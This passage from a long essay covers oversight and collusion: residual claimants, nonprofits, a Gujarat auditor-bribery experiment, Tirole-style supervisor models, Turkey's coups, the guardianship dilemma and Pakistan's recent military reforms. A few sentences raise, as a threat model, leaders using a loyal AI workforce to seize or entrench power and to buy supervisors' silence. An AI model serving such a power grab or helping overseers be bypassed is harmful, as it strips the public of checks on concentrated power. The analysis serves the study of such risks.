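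A residual can therefore make its owner either trustworthy or dangerous, depending on what makes it grow. Alchian and Demsetz's owner pays fixed wages and loses 100 when a worker slacks, so she wants the team to succeed. The budget breaker takes back more in pay than the firm loses in earnings, and so wants the team to fail. In *Why Politics is More Fundamental Than Economics*, Miller and Hammond (1994) extended the objection to other schemes for getting self-interested people to work hard or reveal what they know. They argue that such schemes always leave a residual, and that its owner can enlarge it by distorting the scheme. The owner's promise not to do so is therefore not credible.

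*The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking* (Gaynor 1989) works out when the principal can cheat and designs a way of paying the principal that removes the incentive to cheat. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987) describes a contract that needs no outsider if the partners dislike risk. This "massacre" contract punishes all but one partner when earnings are low. In the example, a lottery would give one partner the whole 900 and the other nine nothing. Each still gets 90 on average, so this won't deter people who are indifferent to risk, but anyone who would rather have 70 for certain than a one-in-ten chance of 900 will work, as long as somebody runs the lottery honestly.

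### When the chief works for the owner

Ownership is a good safeguard against a chief executive who might waste or steal the firm's money. A sole owner loses every pound the chief executive spends on a private jet, so even a selfish owner has a reason to prevent it. She can inspect the books and dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone. Giving managers the same incentive is harder, because the firm has to tie their pay to something it can measure. In his lecture, Holmström gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where powerful bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

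Outsiders get no such protection. Suppose a factory can save 20 million a year by dumping waste that causes 200 million in damage downstream, and expects to pay 5 million in fines and compensation. A selfish owner wants the dumping to go ahead and will dismiss a chief who refuses. Careful monitoring by that owner makes the dumping more likely, because it leaves the chief less freedom to refuse.

An owner may also be tempted by a prize worth more than the firm. Suppose the firm is worth 1 billion, and the chief proposes an illegal scheme that would bring the owner 20 billion if it succeeded and destroy the firm if it failed. If she could lose only the firm, she would profit on average from backing any such scheme with a better than one in 21 chance of success. Becker and Stigler's condition for honest officials applies to her too, and she has too little to lose to meet it. The coups that Forethought's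 researchers describe could tempt an owner because control of a government may be worth far more to her than her company.

Large companies rarely have a sole owner. If a company has a million equal shareholders, a chief who wastes 50 million costs each of them only 50, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon checking the accounts. Like the ten partners, a shareholder who monitors the firm does all the work and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Alchian and Demsetz expected rivals to do much of the monitoring instead. Outsiders can gather enough votes to take over a badly run firm, and ambitious colleagues can try to displace its chief. This competition helps against waste, which lowers the share price and makes the firm cheaper to take over. It helps much less against abuses that investors can't see or that raise the share price.

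A founder who is both chief and majority owner already holds all five rights, including the right to dismiss anyone who objects and the right to sell control to somebody worse. Alchian and Demsetz would see little to fear in this, because they deny that an employer has any more authority than a customer, who can "fire" a grocer by shopping elsewhere, and a worker can leave just as easily. But the worker's freedom to leave is reassuring only while the owner can't replace the workers with a loyal AI workforce, and it doesn't help people who have no contract with the firm to end.

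### Firms that nobody owns

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who have the right both to control it and to receive its profits. Investors usually hold these rights, but lawyers own law firms, and farmers own many of the dairies that buy their milk. He argues that people who deal with a firm without owning it risk exploitation, as farmers do when there is only one dairy for miles. Owning the firm removes that risk, but owners have to monitor the managers, agree with one another and bear the losses. Ownership tends to go to whichever group minimizes the total costs of exploitation and ownership. Law partners, for instance, do similar work and can agree fairly easily on how to run the firm.

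On this account ownership mainly protects the owners. It does little for people who have to trust a firm but can neither own it nor check its work. Hansmann's example in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) is a donor who pays a charity to feed strangers overseas. The donor can't tell whether the food arrived, and an owner could quietly keep the money. A nonprofit has no owner in Hansmann's sense, because the law forbids it to distribute any surplus it earns to the people who control it. They therefore have less to gain by cheating the donor. OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares carry votes but no profit, similarly separate control from profit in AI companies.

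Nobody grows richer by monitoring a nonprofit, so Alchian and Demsetz expected more shirking in nonprofits. A trustee who discovers that the chief executive has misused the organisation gains no money and may lose a friend. Trustees and managers can also reward themselves with salaries, perks or influence, which a ban on distributing profits does little to prevent. Many nonprofits have self-perpetuating boards, whose members choose their own successors, so neither an owner nor an electorate can remove them. Their good conduct then depends on their character or on an outside authority, such as a state attorney general, that has its own reason to investigate.

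## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the problem of bribed supervisors

An outside authority investigating a firm still depends on people who can tell it what happens inside. If the firm pays those people, they have a reason to report whatever suits the firm. The environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had this problem for years. An experiment there offers rare direct evidence on what makes overseers honest, because the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same drains and chimneys.

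### Factories that paid their own auditors

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court responded to weak government inspections by ordering plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the category the experiment later covered hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

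To prevent abuse, the court required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. They could also lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But they still needed plants to hire them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and reviewed them only as a formality. Factory owners then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

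### What the experiment changed

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

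In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

Late that year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might. Benjamin Olken had similarly compared official figures with independent estimates to measure theft from village road projects in Indonesia.

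### Effects on reports and on pollution

The auditors under the old system had been making up results. For dust and soot from boilers, they reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

| System | Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | Colleges' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit |
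|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that figure by about 80%, though some false reporting continued. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

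Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants under the old system account for some of that gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not clearly change.

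Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

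### Who checked the colleges

Nobody repeated the colleges' readings, so the new system also had an unchecked overseer. The colleges do not seem to have covered up for the plants, since nearly four in ten of their readings at plants under the new system were still over the limit. But they also took most of the measurements in the final survey, so a college that favoured those plants would have distorted the evidence for the reform too.

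The colleges were poor targets for a bribe. They were certified only to audit a different category of plant, so they could not win future business from the plants in the experiment. A plant also didn't know in advance whether a college would visit. Most importantly, the summaries that the regulator received after the first year lacked the information it needed to punish particular plants. A plant therefore had little to gain by bribing a college. An auditor had more to gain, but the accuracy bonus could raise the fee for an audit by at most 17,500 rupees, or 350 dollars.

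The researchers were at the top of this chain. They assigned the auditors, controlled the money and compared the readings. They had no financial interest in the plants and needed accurate data for their study. A permanent scheme would need someone else at the top, perhaps officials who deal with the same factories for decades. Duflo and colleagues measured the effects over only two years, and they warn that the gains could shrink if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

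### The price of an honest report

Economists usually analyse such bribes with a model that Jean Tirole circulated in a 1985 working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, and published in 1986. In the model, an agent does the work, a supervisor observes the agent, and a principal, who cannot observe the agent directly, relies on the supervisor's report. In Gujarat, the plant was the agent, the auditor was the supervisor and the regulator was the principal.

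Tirole's supervisor, unlike Rahman's monitor, learns about the agent without any effort. If she and the agent cannot make secret deals, the principal can pay her a flat wage, because she gains nothing by lying. Once secret deals are possible, a flat wage gives her no reason to refuse even a small favour from the agent.

The size of the reward she needs follows from what the agent has at stake. Suppose a truthful report would cost him *S*. He will pay up to *S* to prevent it. Secret payments are usually wasteful, because the two have to hide them or replace cash with favours that are worth less to her than they cost him. If a fraction *k* is lost in this way, the most she can receive is (1 − *k*) × *S*. Her reward *R* for a truthful report must be at least as large:

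*R* ≥ (1 − *k*) × *S*

If the agent has 100 at stake and a fifth of any bribe is lost in the transfer, the supervisor needs a reward of at least 80 to report honestly. A bigger salary helps only if she can lose it by lying, as in Becker and Stigler's model. Suppose the principal rechecks a fifth of all reports, and a supervisor found lying loses future pay worth 200. Lying then costs her 40 on average, which lowers the reward she needs from 80 to 40.

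Under Gujarat's old system, a plant could buy a false report with the ordinary audit fee, so it didn't need to pay in secret and none of the payment's value was lost in the transfer. Once auditors were randomly assigned and paid centrally, a plant had to bribe a stranger in secret, and the colleges' visits gave that stranger something to lose.

Favours can also replace money altogether. Tirole thinks most hidden rewards inside organisations are favours, and he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. A supervisor may also accept a favour for not looking at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this case to Tirole's model. She then has no findings to conceal, but the secret tests Rahman proposed could reveal that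 she wasn't looking.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, point out that if the reward is raised above what the agent stands to lose, he and the supervisor can gain by letting her report him. With a reward of 150 in the example, she could keep 25 and send him 125, of which 100 would reach him and cover his loss.

Harsher penalties for the agent don't avoid the problem, because they raise the bribe he is willing to offer, as Kofman and Lawarrée show in an earlier article, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). If his penalty doubles to 200, the supervisor's reward has to double to 160.

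*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), by the same economists, argues that the principal may even do better by tolerating some bribery. The principal can't tell honest supervisors from dishonest ones, so preventing bribery means rewarding both. Suppose one supervisor in ten would take a bribe, and each truthful report recovers 100 in unpaid tax. Rewarding all ten costs 800 but recovers only 100 more than trusting them would. That reasoning suits a tax office, which can afford to lose some revenue, but not an army in which one bribed supervisor could let a coup succeed.

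### When the prize is control of a state

A monetary reward cannot meet the condition for honesty when the agent wants to seize a state. Suppose control of the state would be worth 1 trillion dollars to him. If a fifth of the bribe is lost in the transfer, the supervisor's reward would have to be 800 billion dollars. A reward that large would also tempt supervisors to invent plots.

He doesn't have the trillion dollars yet, so he can only promise her a share. The promise is worth less than cash because the plot may fail, and because a successful plotter, like the rulers in Myerson's model, may prefer not to pay. But if he promises her 1% of the trillion, the plot has a 10% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance he would then keep his word, the offer is still worth 500 million dollars to her on average, or 2,500 years' salary for an official earning 200,000 dollars a year.

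Fear of punishment can do more than pay to keep a supervisor honest, since a plot that fails nine times in ten will probably send her to prison. But she has less to fear as the plot's chances improve, and a plotter who wins will control the courts. A leader with the loyal AI workforce that Forethought's researchers describe would have better chances than most, and so could secure a supervisor's silence with a smaller promise.

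### Two supervisors who can expose each other

Kofman and Lawarrée observe that putting another supervisor above a corruptible one only continues the regress, because the new one can take bribes too. Taller hierarchies can still help when the danger is laziness. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, leave bribery aside and study overseers who can only keep or dismiss the person directly below them. A single overseer between the voters and an official does little to make the official work harder, but two or more can do better, because the second gives the lowest overseer a reason to judge the official's effort. This works only if the overseers don't yet know how the policy turned out. Once they know, each can keep his job by judging on the result alone, as the voters will, so none of them investigates.

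Kofman and Lawarrée propose countering bribery by having supervisors work in parallel. Suppose Priya and Dev inspect the same factory, find the same violation and report separately. The factory owner would lose 100 if the principal found out, and for simplicity, assume any bribe reaches the inspectors in full. If only one inspector reports the violation, that inspector can prove it and receives 60, while the other suffers a punishment equivalent to losing 60. If the reports agree, neither inspector is rewarded or punished.

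The owner offers each of them 45 to lie, which would leave him with a gain of 10. The table lists Priya's gain first and Dev's second, both on top of their wages.

| | Dev tells the truth | Dev lies |
|---|---|---|
| Priya tells the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −15 |
| Priya lies | −15, 60 | 45, 45 |

Priya and Dev each do better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who each follow their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. To make both of them lie, the owner would have to pay each more than 60, or over 120 in total, which is more than the 100 the lies would protect.

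The scheme is also cheap. A single supervisor would need a reward for every truthful report, and if nothing were lost in the transfer, that reward would use up the entire 100 the principal recovers. Priya and Dev both tell the truth, so the principal never has to pay the 60. The main expense is a second wage, which Kofman and Lawarrée think is why such schemes are uncommon. They suggest using one inside the American tax authority, where confidentiality laws make it almost impossible for outsiders to investigate bribery.

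### When both take the bribe

Priya and Dev will share the bribe if the reward is too small. With a reward of 40, the owner can pay each of them 45, and neither gains by exposing the other. It is still an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, but they are better off if both lie. The reward therefore has to exceed half of what the owner has at stake, which is again impossible when the stake is control of a state.

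They may also collude if they work together for years. With the reward back at 60, exposing Dev would bring Priya 15 more than the bribe this year, but would cost her 45 in every later year if it ended the arrangement. Kofman and Lawarrée accept that repetition makes collusion more likely, and that the principal must keep the supervisors from communicating. Their scheme suits a large organisation that can pick two strangers from a big pool. It is less suited to a small group of senior officials who know one another, or to branches of government that the same party controls.

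Another weakness appears when the principal saves money by sending Dev only some of the times that Priya reports all is well. Increasing the punishment to make up for fewer checks has no effect if Priya expects Dev to take a bribe too, because she then doesn't expect anyone to expose her.

Suppose Dev always goes after Priya, but neither knows the order. Someone who refuses the bribe earns the 60 only if they went second, which happens half the time. Refusing is therefore worth 30 on average, and a bribe of 31 each is enough. Telling them the order doesn't prevent the bribery, because Dev will ask for slightly more than 60, but Priya, expecting him to accept, will lie for almost nothing. The owner can afford to bribe them both in either case.

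Kofman and Lawarrée propose telling Dev only some of the time that he is second, and hiding from Priya and the owner whether he knows. When he knows, he will refuse any bribe smaller than the reward. The owner has already paid Priya and can't profitably offer Dev that much every time, so Priya runs a real risk of exposure. For example, if Dev visits half the time and learns his position on half of those visits, a reward of 90 and a punishment of 220 rule out collusion.

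In Gujarat the colleges always knew that they were checking after an auditor, and they received no reward for exposing one, so in this model the owner could have bribed them. The regulator could make only limited use of their readings, which may have protected the experiment from bribery more than its design did.

### Divided knowledge and short postings

A principal can also divide information among several supervisors, so that each one's silence is worth less to anyone offering a bribe. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that this can make bribery easier to prevent even when every regulator is corruptible.

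Suppose a factory may be hiding one or two violations that save it money. One alone saves it 20, but two together save it 100. A regulator who can see both could demand up to 100 to keep quiet. Now suppose there are two regulators, and each can check for only one of the two violations and doesn't know whether the other exists. A factory with only one violation will refuse to pay more than 20 and may report the demand. A cautious regulator therefore asks for at most 20, and a reward of 20 each is enough to keep both honest.

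The result depends on that caution and on the regulators' ignorance. If they share what they know, they can bargain like a single regulator and demand the full 100. The division also means that a regulator, seeing only part of a factory's business, may miss a danger that is visible only from the whole.

Rotation makes collusion harder because it limits how long people deal with each other. Secret promises are hard to enforce in court, so they depend on the parties expecting to meet again. Tirole suggests this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. But a newcomer knows less, and Duflo and colleagues accept that an auditor who has to learn a company's accounts may need to stay for more than a year.

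Gujarat's old system already required plants to change auditors after three years. The rule achieved little because each plant chose the replacement, and a lenient auditor could expect work from other plants. Rotation helps only if someone other than the supervised party chooses the next supervisor, and whoever chooses can also take bribes. Choosing at random avoids that risk, as long as somebody can check that the draw was random.

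## Turkey's armed forces as guardians of the republic

Unlike a corrupt auditor, who needs someone to pay her, an army can take what it wants by force. Turkish law gave the country's army a duty to protect the republic, and the army overthrew four governments between 1960 and 1997, according to AP's *Turkey redefines armed forces’ duties* (2013). No minister or court could overrule the commanders when they decided that the republic was in danger, so in a crisis they were the highest authority in the Turkish state.

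### A duty with no named judge

Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, a general, founded the republic in 1923, and later officers saw themselves as guardians of his reforms, especially secular government. DW's *A coup against coups in Turkey* (2013) dates the army's task of protecting the republic to 1934. Article 35 of the Internal Service Law, which generals usually cited to justify later coups, entered the army's statutes only after the first coup, in 1960, according to Trend's *President Gul approves bill to change coup article*.

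Article 35 gave the army the duty "to protect and safeguard the Turkish homeland and the Turkish Republic", as translated in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish president approves removal of coup article*. It didn't mention coups or specify who would decide when the republic needed protection and from whom. Since the duty was to the republic, an officer could read it as permission to remove a government he thought was harming the republic. Generals often made this argument, as Arsu reported in *Turkey's Parliament Moves Quickly to Curb Army's Political Power* (2013).

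The National Security Council gave the commanders a regular way to use their influence. It began work in 1962, under the constitution that followed the first coup, and brought commanders and ministers together to advise the cabinet. The 1982 constitution, adopted under military rule, required the cabinet to give priority to the council's decisions.

### The interventions from 1960 to 2007

On 27 May 1960, 38 officers acting outside the chain of command overthrew Prime Minister Adnan Menderes, whose party had won three elections in a row. They said they were protecting democracy from a repressive government, and Menderes had just given a committee of his own deputies the power to investigate the opposition and censor the press. They arrested the chief of the general staff, their own commander, along with the ministers. The new regime hanged Menderes and two of his ministers. When civilians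 returned to government in 1961, members of the junta took lifetime seats in a new Senate.

In March 1971 the commanders issued a letter demanding a strong government that would end political violence and carry out reforms in Atatürk's spirit. They threatened to take power themselves if they didn't get one. Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned the same day. Under the governments that followed, parliament restricted civil liberties and moved legal disputes over the army's administrative decisions from civilian judges to a new military court.

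On 12 September 1980, after political violence had killed thousands of people, General Kenan Evren, the chief of the general staff, took power in the name of national unity and public order. He and four other commanders dissolved parliament, banned all political parties and made the laws themselves. In 1982 voters approved both the commanders' new constitution and Evren's presidency, which lasted until 1989, in a single referendum. The constitution also protected the coup's leaders from prosecution until voters removed that protection in 2010. A court convicted Evren in 2014, when he was 96.

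The generals next moved against Necmettin Erbakan, the country's first Islamist prime minister. At a meeting of the National Security Council on 28 February 1997, they presented him with a list of measures to defend secularism, including limits on religious schooling. Erbakan signed it, and resigned in June under continued pressure. The commanders gained no new legal powers, but they had shown that they could make the government treat their advice as an order. Ministers complied because they expected the commanders to act on their threats and other soldiers to obey the commanders, much as the peasants in Myerson's example obey a leader who has no police.

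That expectation broke down in April 2007, when parliament was about to choose a president. The favourite was Abdullah Gül, an ally of Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan who had once belonged to Erbakan's party. The general staff posted a statement on its website saying that the armed forces were defenders of secularism and would act when necessary. The government replied that the chief of the general staff answered to the prime minister. It called an early election, won almost 47% of the vote and made Gül president. This showed that a government could defy the generals and survive.

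### From the generals to the president

Civilian governments had already begun to reduce the army's powers, partly to meet the European Union's conditions for membership. Reforms in 2001 and 2003 gave civilians a majority on the National Security Council, turned its decisions into recommendations and allowed a civilian to run its staff. Prosecutors later put hundreds of officers on trial for alleged coup plots. Courts overturned the main convictions, partly because prosecutors had relied on fabricated evidence, but by then the trials had broken up much of the army's old leadership.

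In July 2013 parliament rewrote Article 35 to define the army's duty as defending the country against threats from abroad. Three years later, part of the army attempted a coup anyway. In Hurwicz's terms, parliament had changed the legal game, but the officers could still use their tanks in the true game, which includes illegal moves.

On the night of 15 July 2016, rebel soldiers blocked a bridge over the Bosphorus, bombed parliament and made a presenter on state television read out a declaration claiming that a "Peace at Home Council" had taken power to restore secularism and the constitutional order. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a US-based preacher and former ally of Erdoğan. Gülen denied involvement. The plotters had captured the broadcaster, a sound tactic under Singh's account of coups, but Erdoğan, by now president, appeared on a private channel through a video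 call and urged people into the streets. Senior commanders spoke out against the coup and police fought the rebels, so wavering soldiers could see that others had not accepted the new regime. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters, and by morning the coup had failed.

*6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) cites Turkey as an example of how rulers who survive a coup often use it to justify repression. Erdoğan's government dismissed about four in ten generals and admirals. During two years of emergency rule, it also dismissed more than 100,000 other public employees, arrested political opponents and closed newspapers and broadcasters. The authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges within a day of the coup, so the purge also reached people whose job was to check the government.

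In April 2017, during the state of emergency, 51.4% of voters approved a presidential system. The changes abolished the office of prime minister and allowed the president to appoint ministers without parliament's approval, issue decrees and lead a political party. They also abolished the military courts. Ministers now outnumber commanders on the Supreme Military Council, which decides senior promotions, but the president chooses the ministers. Gurbuz (2024), in a thesis on the army's loss of political power, likewise concludes that the balance of power has shifted towards the president.

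Civilian control still has a large advantage over military guardianship, because a president, unlike a general, has to win elections. How much elections protect the public depends on who is free to run. In March 2025 the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival, on corruption charges that his party calls political. The government says the courts are independent. Parliament can put a president on trial only by a two-thirds vote, and the Constitutional Court, where the president appoints 12 of the 15 judges, would hear the case.

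### Why a strong protector is also a threat

Political scientists call the underlying problem the guardianship dilemma. Peter Feaver gave a well-known account of it in a 1996 article. In *Right or Wrong?*, a retrospective on that article, Feaver (2025) describes the task as having a military strong enough to protect society, but suitably sized and obedient enough not to threaten it.

Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose that a general values his present position at 25 and ruling the country at 100, and that attempting a coup costs him 30 whether or not it succeeds. If *p* is his chance of success, he will stay loyal as long as

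25 ≥ 100*p* − 30

so he is safe to employ only while *p* is at most 55%. Every tank the government gives him to fight its enemies also raises *p*. Once his chance passes 55%, the government has to make loyalty more rewarding or coups more costly, or else keep the army weaker than it would like.

Paying soldiers for loyalty works only if they believe the pay will continue. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that anticipate this problem when deciding how strong an army to build. If social conflict over public spending is severe, a government cannot credibly promise its soldiers enough pay, so it avoids a coup by keeping the army small and accepts a weaker defence.

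In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) argue that new democracies have trouble making promises their armies will believe. In their model, a rich elite builds an army to hold down the poor, and must either pay it well or risk a coup. If democracy comes anyway, the new government inherits an army it would like to shrink. Suppose a coup is worth 100 to the officers, and the government can afford to pay them an extra 20 a year. Ten years of payments would be worth 200, enough to keep them loyal. But if the officers expect the government to cut the army after three years, the offer is worth only 60, and they prefer the coup.

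Acemoglu and his colleagues list the regimes that followed Turkey's coups of 1960, 1971 and 1980 among their examples of military dictatorship. Costa Rica avoided military dictatorship by disbanding its army in 1949, and has remained a democracy. Most governments think they need an army, and in Acemoglu and his colleagues' model a foreign threat can make democracy safer, because soldiers have more reason to believe the government will keep paying them when it needs them.

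### When an outside enemy keeps the army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) argues that the usual statement of the dilemma overlooks what happens after a coup. A general who seizes power must still face the country's enemies. The officers who overthrew Mali's president in 2012, for instance, still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. Officers have little to gain from taking power if the enemy is likely to win.

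In McMahon and Slantchev's model, each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. If the ruler's palace guard has a strength of 1, an army with a strength of 4 has a 4/5 chance of succeeding in a coup. The army also has a 4/5 chance of beating a foreign enemy with a strength of 1, but only an even chance against one with a strength of 4. The general keeps his position, or the presidency if he has seized it, only if the army then beats the enemy.

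With the same values as before, a loyal general's expected payoff is 25 times his chance of beating the enemy. A disloyal general's is 100 times that chance times his chance of winning the coup, minus the cost of 30.

| Army's strength | Enemy's strength | Chance of beating the enemy | General's payoff from loyalty | General's payoff from a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 12.5 | −5 |
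| 1 | 4 | 20% | 5 | −20 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 20 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 12.5 | 10 |

The weak army is always loyal but often loses. The strong army attempts a coup when the enemy is weak. It stays loyal when the enemy is strong, because the general would suffer all the losses of a coup with only an even chance of keeping what he gained.

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can therefore always prevent a coup. Against the weak enemy, she can raise the army's strength to about 2.2, the highest level at which the general will stay loyal, and the general wins 69% of the time. She runs a risk when only the general knows how strong the enemy is. If she wrongly assumes that the enemy is weak and stops at 2.2, the army will lose about 65% of the time. If she wrongly assumes that it is strong and raises the army's strength to 4, she invites a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that disagreement about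 a threat, rather than its size, makes coups likely.

McMahon and Slantchev point to studies showing that coups are rarer during wars and international crises, when rulers and generals can both see the danger. Those studies offer other explanations, however, such as the public rallying behind the government, and disagreement between rulers and generals is hard to measure directly. McMahon and Slantchev also object that Besley and Robinson's model can't explain why coups happen, because none happen in it. They argue that a democracy has a reason to keep the promises that Acemoglu and colleagues think soldiers would doubt, because it can't disband an army overnight.

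Turkey only partly fits McMahon and Slantchev's model. In the model, the enemy remains after a coup, but in 1960 and 1997 the officers saw the elected government itself as the threat. A coup removes such a threat, so it becomes more attractive as the threat seems more serious. The army also decided for itself how serious the threat was.

An army can betray a ruler without a coup if it stands aside while an uprising succeeds (Paine, 2022, *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*). A competent army can often expect to survive under the new regime, so it has little reason to save the old one unless the rebels threaten the whole elite.

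### Creating a rival force

Many rulers try to protect themselves from the army by creating a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force. This strategy is known as counterbalancing. The second force reports to the government outside the army's chain of command and operates near the places that coup plotters need to capture.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this. She used data on security forces and examined sixteen coup attempts in detail. Her full dataset, which De Bruin (2021) describes, covers 375 forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Rival forces could make it harder for plotters to coordinate, but they mattered more because some of their members had a reason to fight. A presidential guard, for example, may expect a new regime to disband it.

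Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts. An attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, possibly because soldiers resented the competition. This could cancel the benefit at first. In a made-up example, a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2%. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 7% in its first year. The risk that year is 2.1%, slightly higher than before. If the resentment then fades and the chance of an attempt returns to 4%, the risk falls to 1.2%, but the ruler benefits only if still in power after the first year.

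The type of force may also matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's book, reports that in the data, creating militias or intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt the following year, while creating presidential guards or militarised police had no clear effect. Outcomes varied in individual cases. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard and still lost power in a coup in 1966, whereas the leaders of Sierra Leone and Cuba set up paramilitary police and survived. De Bruin accepts that she cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

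A second force can also turn a coup into a civil war, because the plotters face armed opposition. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and another coup in 1965 that led to a civil war. De Bruin finds that armed counterweights make such escalation more likely. Another reviewer, Gutmann, wrote that his research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

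Even when counterbalancing works, it mainly protects the ruler. The army and the guard can block each other, but if both obey the president, neither protects the public from the president. The Turkish police who resisted the 2016 coup attempt helped save an elected government, which then purged the courts.

### Pakistan's army gains power through parliament

Pakistan's generals seized power from civilian governments in 1958, 1977 and 1999. In *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, Andreopoulos argues that Field Marshal Asim Munir, the current army chief, has instead gained a privileged position within civilian institutions. Andreopoulos thinks this arrangement is proving more durable than open military rule and attracts less condemnation abroad.

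Pakistan's 27th Constitutional Amendment became law on 13 November 2025 and took effect at once, according to the Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025). It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post that EUAA's *Major judicial and constitutional reforms* says is designed to go automatically to the army chief. Related legislation gave the army chief, Asim Munir, five years in the combined role and restarted his term, according to The News' *Asim Munir to be COAS for another 5 years*.

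Officers of Munir's rank keep that rank, their uniform and their privileges for life, and JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) reports that they also have lifetime immunity from arrest and criminal proceedings. A sitting parliament gave Munir this immunity, whereas Evren had to overthrow a government before he could write his own. According to LEAP Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, removing the Chief of Defence Forces takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, which makes his position more secure than the prime minister's.

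In August 2026, Parliament added to these powers by passing a new Defence Forces Act, which gave Munir operational command of the armed forces and authority to dismiss most of their personnel, as The Express Tribune reported in *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). Parliament also amended the law on nuclear command to give his office the role of the chairman, whose post had been abolished. The opposition boycotted the vote, complaining that members had not received copies of the bills, and the law minister told them to look on their tablets. Andreopoulos notes that the act went from cabinet approval to the president's signature in a single day.

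The act's stated purposes include coordinating the services in joint operations, which a single commander may well do better. But putting forces that might have resisted one another under one officer is the opposite of counterbalancing. Some separation remains, because Munir is still formally accountable to the government for his command and cannot use the act to dismiss officers appointed under Article 243 of the constitution, which covers the heads of the services.

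The 27th Amendment also weakened the courts that might have checked these changes. An amendment passed in October 2024 had created special benches for constitutional cases within the Supreme Court and ended the judges' majority on the commission that chose the benches' members. The 27th turned those benches into a separate Federal Constitutional Court. Two of the Supreme Court's most senior judges resigned in protest on the day the amendment became law.

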